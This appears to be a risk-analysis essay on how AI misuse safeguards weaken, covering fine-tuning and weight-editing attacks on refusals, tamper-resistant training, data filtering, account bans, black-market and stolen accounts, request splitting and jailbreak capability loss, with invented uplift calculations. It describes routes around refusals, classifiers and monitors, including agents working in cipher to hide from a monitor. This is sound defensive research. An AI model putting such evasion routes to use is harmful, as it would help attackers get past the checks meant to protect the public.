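A refusal rate can also miss part of the damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on another ordinary instruction dataset. The model still refused most harmful prompts, but some of its answers included threats and sexual insults that the original model never produced.

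The risk from fine-tuning depends on how many customers fine-tune a model, how often this weakens its refusals, and how many harmful requests the resulting products receive. An analyst can't estimate it from how many people try to remove refusals, because no attacker is involved when they weaken this way. In the invented stack, raising the refusals' miss probability from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the risk. If the tutor is also open to anyone, the provider's access controls have screened the company but not its users, and the risk is four times the original. Anyone who finds the product can benefit from the weaker refusals without any skill. But the company has no reason to hide the weakening, and a refusal test before launch could reveal it.

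### Making refusals harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals harder to remove. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, links harmful and useful skills so that training the model to be harmful also damages its general ability.

Developers of defences against fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps. But according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models each and found none that resisted all the attacks while preserving capability. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version published by TAR's developers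 did better, reducing the worst score by 0.12, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

Defences can still help against a weak attack. When the attack used few training steps and little harmful data, a defence called Booster cut the post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. This is useful to a provider that can limit its customers' training, but someone who has the weights can train for longer.

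Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, edited model weights directly instead of fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, this raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 13% to 85% without a defence, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answers it. When one version was selected in advance using other requests, attack success was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, so TAR held up well against a single edit. Its resistance to the full search is less clear, because the paper gives attack success as both 33% and 77% on another set of requests. When Kuo and colleagues also trained for resistance to such edits, attack success fell by 10% to 20%.

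An attacker with several ways to remove refusals pays only for the cheapest:

cost of removal = min(cost of fine-tuning, cost of editing the weights, cost of a jailbreak)

Making fine-tuning take a hundred times more effort achieves nothing if editing the weights directly already took less. With open weights, only one person has to remove the safeguards, because even a novice can then download the modified model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The defence therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish such a model, so tamper resistance seems more valuable as a delay than as a permanent layer.

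### Leaving less to unlock

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge even if an attacker removes its refusals. This lowers *s₁*, the attacker's chance of success with the model's help, towards *s₀*, the chance of success without that help.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker's chance of success is *s₀* = 0.01 without the model's help and *s₁* = 0.1 with it. If the original stack gives help in 0.5% of attempts, the attacker's overall chance is 0.01045. Filtering that cuts *s₁* to 0.02 lowers this only to 0.01005. After an open release with the refusals removed, the same filtering lowers the overall chance from 0.1 to 0.02, so filtering helps most when the other layers are gone.

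In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing about 8% of the pretraining documents because they contained terms linked to dangerous biology. The models did much worse on questions about such biology, with no apparent loss in other areas. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards the team added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those safeguards but didn't restore the missing knowledge.

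Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, even though it knew less about medicine. A developer can therefore use both data filtering and refusal training.

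A 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean an attacker needs 7,000 times the effort. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering. When they also trained the model during pretraining to get worse at medical text, it needed 2.09 million, which is about 20 times as much as with document filtering alone but only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

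O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood about 3,000 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model. The studies used different subjects, filters and model sizes, but much of the gap may come from what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted medical papers, which can improve as a model picks up the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. The factual test is more useful for a risk model because it is closer to what an attacker needs, though neither test shows whether an attacker could carry out an attack.

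Attackers can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. They argue that the model would add little, since someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This argument is convincing for simple facts but less so for a novice who has the passage and can't follow it, because language models explain difficult text well.

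Filtering also has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear drop in biology performance compared with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling of harmful material at scale as a critical challenge for filtering.

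The subject also matters. Growing a pathogen depends on specialised knowledge that a developer can try to leave out of a model. Writing code to attack a water plant depends much more on general programming skill, which a developer can hardly remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

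## Weakened access controls and account bans

Access controls stop some people from getting an account, and they also affect what everyone else can do once they have one, including how easily they can find a gap in the classifiers. The 0.5 in the invented stack covers only the first effect. Access controls look like the least important layer there because they miss half of the novices they should stop, and losing them entirely only doubles the total.

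### What an account limits

Identity checks keep some attackers out, and bans remove others later. Rate limits and bans also slow the attackers who remain, because a rate limit caps each account's daily requests and a banned attacker has to find another account. A rate limit slows attackers only while accounts are hard to get, since someone with ten accounts can send ten times as many requests a day.

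Fewer requests also mean less probing, which is sending many versions of a request to learn which ones the classifiers let through. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that an attacker looking for his own jailbreak needs 2,000 tries on average, and that the developer bans each account after 100. His chance of finding a jailbreak is 4.9% with one account and 63% with 20. If the classifiers miss 90% of requests that use the jailbreak and 5% of the rest, their average miss probability against such attackers rises from 0.09 with one account each to 0.59 with 20, even though the classifiers themselves are unchanged.

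The simple product leaves out this effect. An analyst who records cheap replacement accounts only as weaker access controls can at most raise the 0.5 to 1, which would double the total. In this example, half of the attackers still never get a first account, so the 0.5 stays the same, yet the total rises more than sixfold, from 0.009 to 0.059. The effect could be larger in practice, because an attacker can use what he learns from each blocked request on his next account. The analyst therefore has to make the classifiers' miss probability depend on how many tries the ban policy allows.

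Refusals can also weaken when accounts are easy to replace. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a high-risk flag on an account makes Astra's refusals stricter. A replacement account presumably starts without that flag.

The number of attempts an attacker gets also affects how to interpret test results. OpenAI reports how well Astra resists adaptive attackers at different numbers of attempts, and the ban policy helps determine which of those results applies to a real attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Someone with 20 accounts that each last 400 requests has 8,000 calls, so this test may overstate how well the safeguards would resist that person.

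Bans do little against an attacker whose requests all look acceptable, because the developer has little reason to impose one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions, its testers split a hacking task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each time with help from a less capable model. The approach took a lot of manual work.

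### Testing bans separately

Clymer and colleagues propose evaluating bans separately from the other safeguards. Testers keep their accounts in the main evaluation, because repeatedly losing them would leave less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. The developer tells testers when the system would have banned them and adds the time they would have lost to their scores, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. To find out how much time to add, a second team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts.

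In the invented example, 2,000 tries at 100 a day take 20 days and set off 20 bans. If a replacement account takes two days to get, then

evasion cost = 20 + 20 × 2 = 60 days

If a replacement takes only 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours, then

evasion cost = 20 + 20 × 0.1 = 22 days

The search is the same in both cases, so testing only the refusals and classifiers would show no change. The amount of extra harm depends on how many attackers would have given up between day 22 and day 60.

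Even 22 days may be too high, because a tester who loses two days with every ban has reason to work carefully. Suppose a careless search takes only 10 days but sets off 40 bans. It would take 90 days in total if each ban adds two days, so nobody would choose it, but only 14 days if each ban adds 0.1 days. To find out whether testers would change their approach, the developer has to repeat the main evaluation with the lower penalty. Putting the new replacement time into the old test records wouldn't show this, because those testers were working under the higher penalty.

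Clymer and colleagues say the second team's evaluation needs to be done only once for a given set of identity checks. This seems too optimistic, because the time needed to replace an account also depends on who is selling accounts, which can change while the checks stay the same. The second team also can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much faster an attacker could get an account illegally, such as by buying a stolen one. That estimate may determine whether the answer is closer to 60 days or to 22.

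### What a replacement account costs

Criminals sell access to AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, and some promise a free replacement if the developer bans the first account. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, described this market to the Financial Times, according to 龙 in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. At a 97% discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6, and 20 subscriptions would cost $120. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, so these prices would hardly stop him.

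Some sellers shield their customers from account bans. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that pools accounts with free bonus credit, routes each customer's requests through one of them, and charges 5% to 15% of the official price. Researchers at Okta, an identity-security company, found that it had about 880 users. If Anthropic bans one account, the service can presumably switch to another, perhaps without delaying the customer. Pooling also mixes many people's requests in one account, which should make it harder to connect the steps of a single person's attack.

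Other attackers steal access from legitimate users. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026), another article on Okta's research, describes how malware on the victim's computer copies API keys, which let a program use the model, and session tokens, which keep a browser logged in. Someone with a valid token can take over the session without logging in or passing a second identity check. Okta examined data from 5,871 infected machines and found thousands of valid tokens and several dozen API keys, though many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins.

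There is some evidence that attackers use stolen AI API keys for hacking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, relays a report by the security company Bitsight that an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums uses such keys.

Buying an account is still risky. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026) reports that Russian buyers of Claude accounts overpay for logins that may not work. The Hacker News warns that resellers may secretly substitute a cheaper model, and that those who forward requests can read all of them. Someone planning a serious crime through such a reseller would therefore have to show his questions to a stranger.

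Stricter identity checks may also help people who sell ways around them. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* reports that Anthropic added biometric checks for some users and restricted access from mainland China, among other places. Researchers and developers argue that such measures fed a market for workarounds. Much of that account comes from an online forum. Many buyers in China just want a service they can't otherwise get, so the size of the market is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

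None of these reports measures how long a banned user takes to get another working account or what share of banned users come back, and both are needed to estimate the time lost to evading a ban. The offers of free replacements make 0.1 days more plausible than two days for someone who already has a reliable seller, but a novice may need much longer to find such a seller.

### Accounts with fewer safeguards

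An attacker who replaces a banned account with another ordinary one still faces the same safeguards, but using a vetted user's account can remove some of them.

Anthropic sells one model in two versions with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public. Its safeguards against hacking use a probe and a classifier modelled on the newer Constitutional Classifiers. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles flagged requests. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some safeguards for vetted people and organisations. In September 2026, the relaxed safeguards covered the life sciences, and Anthropic planned to add cybersecurity soon.

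A stolen Mythos account with cyber access would give the thief both more answers and a more capable model. In a test on known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences absent, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks because of the switch. In the risk model, the theft raises both *a*, the probability of getting help, and *s₁*, the chance of success with that help. The theft does not remove the refusals that Anthropic trained into the weights.

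OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026 as a pilot, which OpenAI described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) as an "identity and trust-based framework". It later became Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guardrails but leaves the model's own refusals. Daybreak Red offers a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI reports in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

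Removing the guardrails made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model refused nearly all of these requests anyway. It let through far more requests on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so someone who stole a Blue account and also had a jailbreak could gain much more than these figures suggest.

OpenAI first restricted advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers, with Blue access to follow. The testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI tested its models on 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Astra with Blue access succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits that could run any code. A stolen Blue account can therefore become more dangerous when the model changes, so an analyst can't apply one model's numbers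 to the next.

| Stolen or wrongly approved account | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, life sciences | Some blocks on biology requests | Trained refusals, blocks on hacking |
| Mythos 5.1, cybersecurity (planned in September 2026) | The probe and classifier for hacking, and the switch to an older model | Trained refusals |
| Daybreak Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol | System-level guardrails on hacking requests | Trained refusals, monitoring |
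| Daybreak Red with GPT-5.6-Cyber | The same guardrails and most refusals of advanced hacking requests | Monitoring |
| Daybreak Blue with Astra | Some blocks on advanced hacking requests | Monitoring, blocks on the highest-risk help |

Account theft and wrongful approval remove the same layers but need different remedies. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. This doesn't stop an attacker whom OpenAI approved by mistake, because he has his own key. It may also not stop a thief who steals a session token, because he doesn't have to log in.

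OpenAI has also reduced what some stolen API keys can do. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that individuals lose Blue access through the API from 20 November 2026. Their keys continue to work, but with the usual refusals, so stealing one no longer gives a thief that access. Business accounts can keep Blue access through the API, so a key stolen from one can still provide it.

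The more people a developer approves, the more likely it is that an attacker will get hold of at least one account. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If there were 3,000 accounts, and an attacker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting any given one in a year, he would have a 95% chance of getting at least one. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the reports on resale and theft can't be used to estimate the real rate because they describe no case involving a Daybreak or Mythos 5.1 account.

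## From easier bypass to expected harm

In the invented example, cheap replacement accounts cut the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards from 60 days to 22. A developer deciding whether it can accept this needs to know how many more attacks would succeed. Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" that converts the change in time into a change in successful attacks. It treats safeguards as a delay. An attacker can eventually get his answers, but jailbreaks and new accounts take time, and he may give up before he finishes.

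### The uplift model

The risk model compares the risk without the AI assistant to the risk when the developer deploys it with safeguards. As an intermediate step, it uses the pre-mitigation model, which has no safeguards and answers every request.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | 20 |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | $1 billion |
| T | Time an attacker invests before he gives up | 14 days plus an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 40 |
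| p_none(t) | Chance of success after *t* days without the assistant | 1% from day 200, zero before |
| p_pre(t) | The same with the pre-mitigation model | 1% from day 20, zero before |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day | 3 |
| E(r) | Time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered | 60 days for 60 requests |

Red-teaming provides *E(r)*, and experts estimate the rest, partly from tests of what the model can do. Here *a* and *Q* are counts, though they stood for probabilities in earlier sections. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, so all the hypothetical attackers persist for at least 14 days.

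The risk without the assistant is

R_none = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) · f(t) dt

where *f(t)* is the probability density of *T*. The integral takes the chance of success after each length of time and weights it by how many attackers stop at that point. The equation as printed in the paper has *p_pre* in place of *p_none*. This must be a slip, since it would make the world without the assistant as risky as one with no safeguards, and the uplift of a safeguarded model would come out negative.

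Safeguards enter through a single equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker needs *r/Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, he needs another *E(r)* days to get the same answers, and then has the same chance of success. In the example, 60 requests take 20 days at three a day, and evading the safeguards takes 60 more days. By day 80 he has the answers he would otherwise have had by day 20, so *p_post(80)* = *p_pre(20)* = 0.01. Repeating this for every *r* moves each point of the pre-mitigation curve to the right without lowering it.

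The developer then puts *p_post* into the same integral to get *R_post*, and

uplift = R_post − R_none

The equation leaves out the attacker's option of giving up on the assistant and working without it. If evasion took 300 days, the equation would give a finish on day 320, although he could finish alone on day 200, so the uplift would again be negative. An analyst should therefore use whichever of *p_post* and *p_none* is higher at each time.

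### What the lost days are worth

In the invented example, the chance of success is zero until the work is done and 1% afterwards. The integral therefore reduces to 1% of the share of attackers who persist long enough. If the work and the evasion together take *t* days,

expected successes per year = 20 × 0.01 × e^(−(t − 14)/40)

| Situation (invented example) | Days of evasion | Total days | Attackers who persist | Expected successes per year |
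|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 20 | 86% | 0.172 |
| Careless search, banned accounts replaced instantly | 10 | 30 | 67% | 0.134 |
| Careful search, replacement takes 0.1 days | 22 | 42 | 50% | 0.099 |
| Careful search, replacement takes two days | 60 | 80 | 19% | 0.038 |
| No AI assistant | none | 200 | 1% | 0.002 |

Cheap accounts raise the uplift from 0.036 to 0.097 successes a year, not counting the 0.002 that would happen anyway. At $1 billion per success, the expected damage rises by about $61 million a year.

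A developer can also run the calculation backwards. Suppose it will accept an uplift of at most 0.05 successes a year, another invented number. The safeguards must then delay attackers by at least 48 days. If the search takes 20 days and sets off 20 bans, each replacement account must take at least 1.4 days to get. The developer can compare that figure with what account sellers offer.

Removing every safeguard multiplies the number of successes by only 4.5 here, whereas in the invented stack it multiplied the chance of getting help on a single attempt by 200. The results are compatible because people here keep trying for weeks.

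How much the lost days matter depends on how long attackers keep trying, so the next table varies the average time they continue after the first 14 days.

| Average persistence after day 14 (invented example) | Successes with 60 days of evasion | Successes with 22 days | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 45 | 0.012 |
| 40 days | 0.038 | 0.099 | 2.6 | 0.061 |
| 200 days | 0.144 | 0.174 | 1.2 | 0.030 |

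The weakening multiplies impatient attackers' successes by 45, but the starting number is almost zero. Very patient attackers mostly outlast the safeguards with or without the weakening, and more than half of their 0.144 successes would happen without the assistant. The weakening adds the most harm when the typical attacker would give up between the old delay and the new one. A developer that knows only how many days of delay it has lost can't tell which row applies.

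Averaging the time attackers need to evade the safeguards can also understate the risk. Suppose half of the attackers need 10 days and the other half need 110. The average is still 60, but the expected number of successes is 0.073 instead of 0.038, because two thirds of the faster half persist long enough to finish. This is why the model treats *E(r)* as a random variable, and why a developer should calculate the risk for each tester's result before averaging.

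### Whether AI only saves time

The model relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The most doubtful is that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.

A laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, offers a partial test. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers recorded what share of each group had finished each task by each day, so their curves are a rare measured counterpart to *p_none(t)* and *p_pre(t)*.

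On one task, growing cells, the group with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average, which fits the idea that AI saves time. By the end, 69% of them had succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain that difference. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. These numbers are too small to rule out either a sizeable benefit or no benefit.

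*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI answered difficult computer-based biology questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so slowness probably doesn't explain the gap. Some people seem unable to do such work without help, however long they try. But answering questions is much easier than laboratory work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that much of this advantage disappears in the laboratory.

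The equations can account for a gain in ability if experts draw *p_pre* with a higher ceiling than *p_none*. This matters most when attackers are patient. In the example where attackers persist for 200 days on average, the uplift with 60 days of evasion is 0.065 if everyone who finishes has a 1% chance of success. If attackers without AI have only a quarter of that chance, the uplift is 0.124, and an analyst who assumed the same ceiling for *p_pre* and *p_none* would miss nearly half of it.

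The equations can't account for changes in the number of attempts, the damage, or the attackers' persistence, because they assume these are the same in both worlds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI raised risk through the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, with no single factor dominating. Most of those estimates came from language models simulating experts, and the paper advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The estimates are a reason to include all four factors, but they aren't evidence of how large each one is.

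*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* includes the extra attempts as a fraction of the existing number and gives them their own chance of success. The uplift model could include them by using a higher *a* for the world with the assistant. If the news that accounts are cheap raised the hypothetical number of attempts from 20 to 30 a year, the expected successes with 22 days of evasion would rise from 0.099 to 0.149. Keeping *a* fixed is therefore conservative only if the developer sets it at the highest number of attempts that weak safeguards might attract.

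### How many requests an attack needs

Clymer and colleagues say that their approach is difficult to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. One reason is that it assumes nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. Someone who gets what he needs in an afternoon isn't making an "attempt" by their definition, so he is left out of the model.

The other reason is that an attacker with only a few requests may not be delayed much. In the example, the attacker might spend the 60 days of evasion searching for a universal jailbreak and then get all his answers easily, or he might spend a day on each of 60 requests. The expected number of successes is the same either way. But another attacker who needs only three answers would still need 60 days to find the universal jailbreak, while working on each request separately would take him three days.

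The novice who wants attack code for a water plant may need few answers, since working code is useful as soon as he has it. The number of requests is an even worse measure of harm for models that act on their own, such as Astra, because a single instruction might replace weeks of questions.

The model also assumes that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more. In the example safety case, experts put this number at three. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. One request may take several prompts, so the figures don't contradict each other, but *Q* depends heavily on what counts as a request.

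Clymer and colleagues advise choosing an upper bound for *Q*, the number of requests per day, to keep the estimate cautious. This works for the red-teaming, where the developer patches a jailbreak after testers have used it for a day's worth of requests, because a higher *Q* gives testers more answers before the patch. In the central equation, however, a higher *Q* can lower the estimated risk, because the same 20 days of work contain more requests, each of which may require evasion. At one day of evasion per request, three requests a day give 60 days of delay and 0.038 successes a year, while one request a day gives 20 days of delay and 0.104 successes a year. A cautious analyst should therefore try low values of *Q* in the equation as well as high values in the tests.

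### Other ways to get the same help

In the model, attackers ask a safeguarded assistant the same questions in the same order as an unguarded one, but real attackers can change their questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes attackers who use a weak model without safeguards for the openly harmful parts and ask a strong, guarded model only questions that look innocent. Evasion then takes almost no effort. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards, so *E(r)* was apparently close to zero for their questions. Those questions also had legitimate uses, which makes them the hardest kind for a safeguard to block.

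Attackers can also switch to a different assistant. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, and warn that someone who fails with one model could try another. This affects the baseline in the uplift model, because rival assistants would still be available if the developer didn't deploy its own.

Suppose a rival's assistant lets the invented attacker finish in 35 days, including evasion. Without the developer's assistant, the expected successes are 0.118 a year. Cutting the time needed to evade the developer's safeguards from 60 days to 22 adds nothing, since attackers would need 42 days in total with its assistant and would still prefer the rival's. If evasion took 10 days, they would switch, and the expected successes would rise to 0.134 a year. A weak layer does little harm while a rival's assistant is easier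 to misuse, but it does the full harm as soon as the rival repairs its safeguards. A developer that counts on the rival's weakness should at least recalculate whenever the rival releases an update.

The estimate also assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year and are independent of each other. Independence matters less for the expected number of successes, because expected values add up whether or not the events are related. Sharing of methods among attackers matters more. If there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a method that makes evasion free for the whole year, the expected successes rise from 0.038 to 0.052. A third of that total comes from the one year in ten when everyone has the method, so a developer could see several quiet years and conclude that its estimate was too high.

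### How well a jailbroken model works

In the central equation, an attacker who has evaded the safeguards is as likely to succeed as one with the pre-mitigation model. But a jailbreak may make the model's answers worse. For example, the model may make mistakes if the attacker has to write the question in one cipher and read the answer in another. Researchers call this loss of quality a "jailbreak tax", and in earlier work it ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack.

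Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the loss on five of Anthropic's Claude models. They collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, professional red-teamers and published research. Of these, 19 disguise text with a cipher, and the rest use tricks such as role-play, injected instructions or strings of optimised gibberish. The test questions were harmless multiple-choice problems, mostly in biology, because dangerous ones would have been unsafe to use. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model, such as asking it to decode the question first, and kept the best result. They did the same without a jailbreak and calculated

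relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with jailbreak ÷ accuracy without)

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 84% | 76% | 8% |

The figures are averages over the five sets of questions. More capable models lost less, largely because they could decode ciphers that weaker models could not. At its maximum thinking effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets, but its accuracy at planning DNA cloning still fell from 97% to 73%. Performance generally fell more on questions that require reasoning than on those that test memory, although five sets are too few to be sure of the pattern.

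A serious attacker would choose the best jailbreak, so an average over 28 of them is a poor guide to the risk from such an attacker. Under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack by Davies and colleagues, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy at maximum thinking effort. On three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers, the attack got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifier. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did not make the answers any worse. Some elaborate ciphers also evaded the classifier, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

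Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as a research agent, using tools and delegating parts of the job to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the ordinary questions. The agents had instructions to keep working in cipher so that a monitor couldn't read their work, but they followed them only part of the time. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how much performance a skilled attacker would lose, whether or not the attacker had to stay hidden throughout.

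In the invented example, even a large loss of accuracy changes the estimate only modestly if it just forces the attacker to redo some of the work. If losing a third of the accuracy extends the work from 20 days to 30, and there is no other obstacle, the expected successes fall from 0.172 to 0.134 a year. An 8% loss lowers them to about 0.165, and a 40% loss to 0.123.

But this assumes that the attacker notices wrong answers. If all 60 answers must be right and he can't check any of them, a 2% loss of accuracy on each cuts his chance of success by 70%. A novice in a laboratory may be closer to this case than a programmer who can run his code to see whether it works. Still, a developer has no good way to know which errors an attacker will catch, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on a jailbreak making the model less capable.

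Clymer and colleagues' red-teaming already accounts for some of the loss in answer quality that jailbreaks cause. They grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's answer, and testers move on only when the score is high enough. If a jailbreak garbles the answers, testers need longer to get good ones, and *E(r)* rises. Subtracting a jailbreak tax as well would count the same loss twice. Assuming no loss matters more in their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, where the assistant behaves exactly like the pre-mitigation model from then on. According to Zhu and colleagues' results, that assumption is nearly accurate for the strongest attack on a capable model and overstates the risk for most other attacks. Their study covers only one company's models, but if its trend continues, newer ones such as Fable 5.1 should lose even less capability when jailbroken.

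### Which claims fail when a layer weakens

The uplift estimate is one piece of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues' main claim is that the safeguarded assistant doesn't add risk above that level. They support it with three others:

- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one known pathway.
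- While the safeguards and the developer's policies are in force, this pathway stays below the limit, because:
  - the developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month of noticing it,
  - its evaluations don't underestimate the risk over the coming month, even if the safeguards suddenly fail,
  - its current estimate is below the limit.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

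The claim about the evaluations depends on other claims, such as that the testers are more skilled than novices and that the estimate of how much bans hinder misuse isn't too high. Different kinds of degradation undermine different claims.

| What changes | Claim that fails first |
|---|---|
| A new universal jailbreak spreads | The current estimate is below the limit, if the lower evasion cost pushes it over |
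| Fine-tuning weakens a customer's model | The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use |
| Replacement accounts get cheaper | The evaluation doesn't overestimate the cost of bans |
| A thief uses a vetted researcher's account | The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use |
| Attackers split the job into innocent questions | The test requests represent what attackers ask |
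| The developer releases the weights | The safeguards stay in place, and the developer can correct the deployment within a month |

The claim that safeguards stay in place has the weakest support. Clymer and colleagues support it with the judgement that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That may be fair for their hypothetical assistant, which people can only use through the developer's servers. It doesn't fit a developer that sells fine-tuning, since Murphy and colleagues removed refusals through such services for about $50. Clymer and colleagues also word the claim in two ways. In the summary, the safeguards "maintain effectiveness", which any serious new jailbreak would disprove. In the full version, they only have to stay in place or improve, so a classifier that had become useless would still satisfy the claim as long as it was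 running. The summary's wording is better for a developer worried about degradation.

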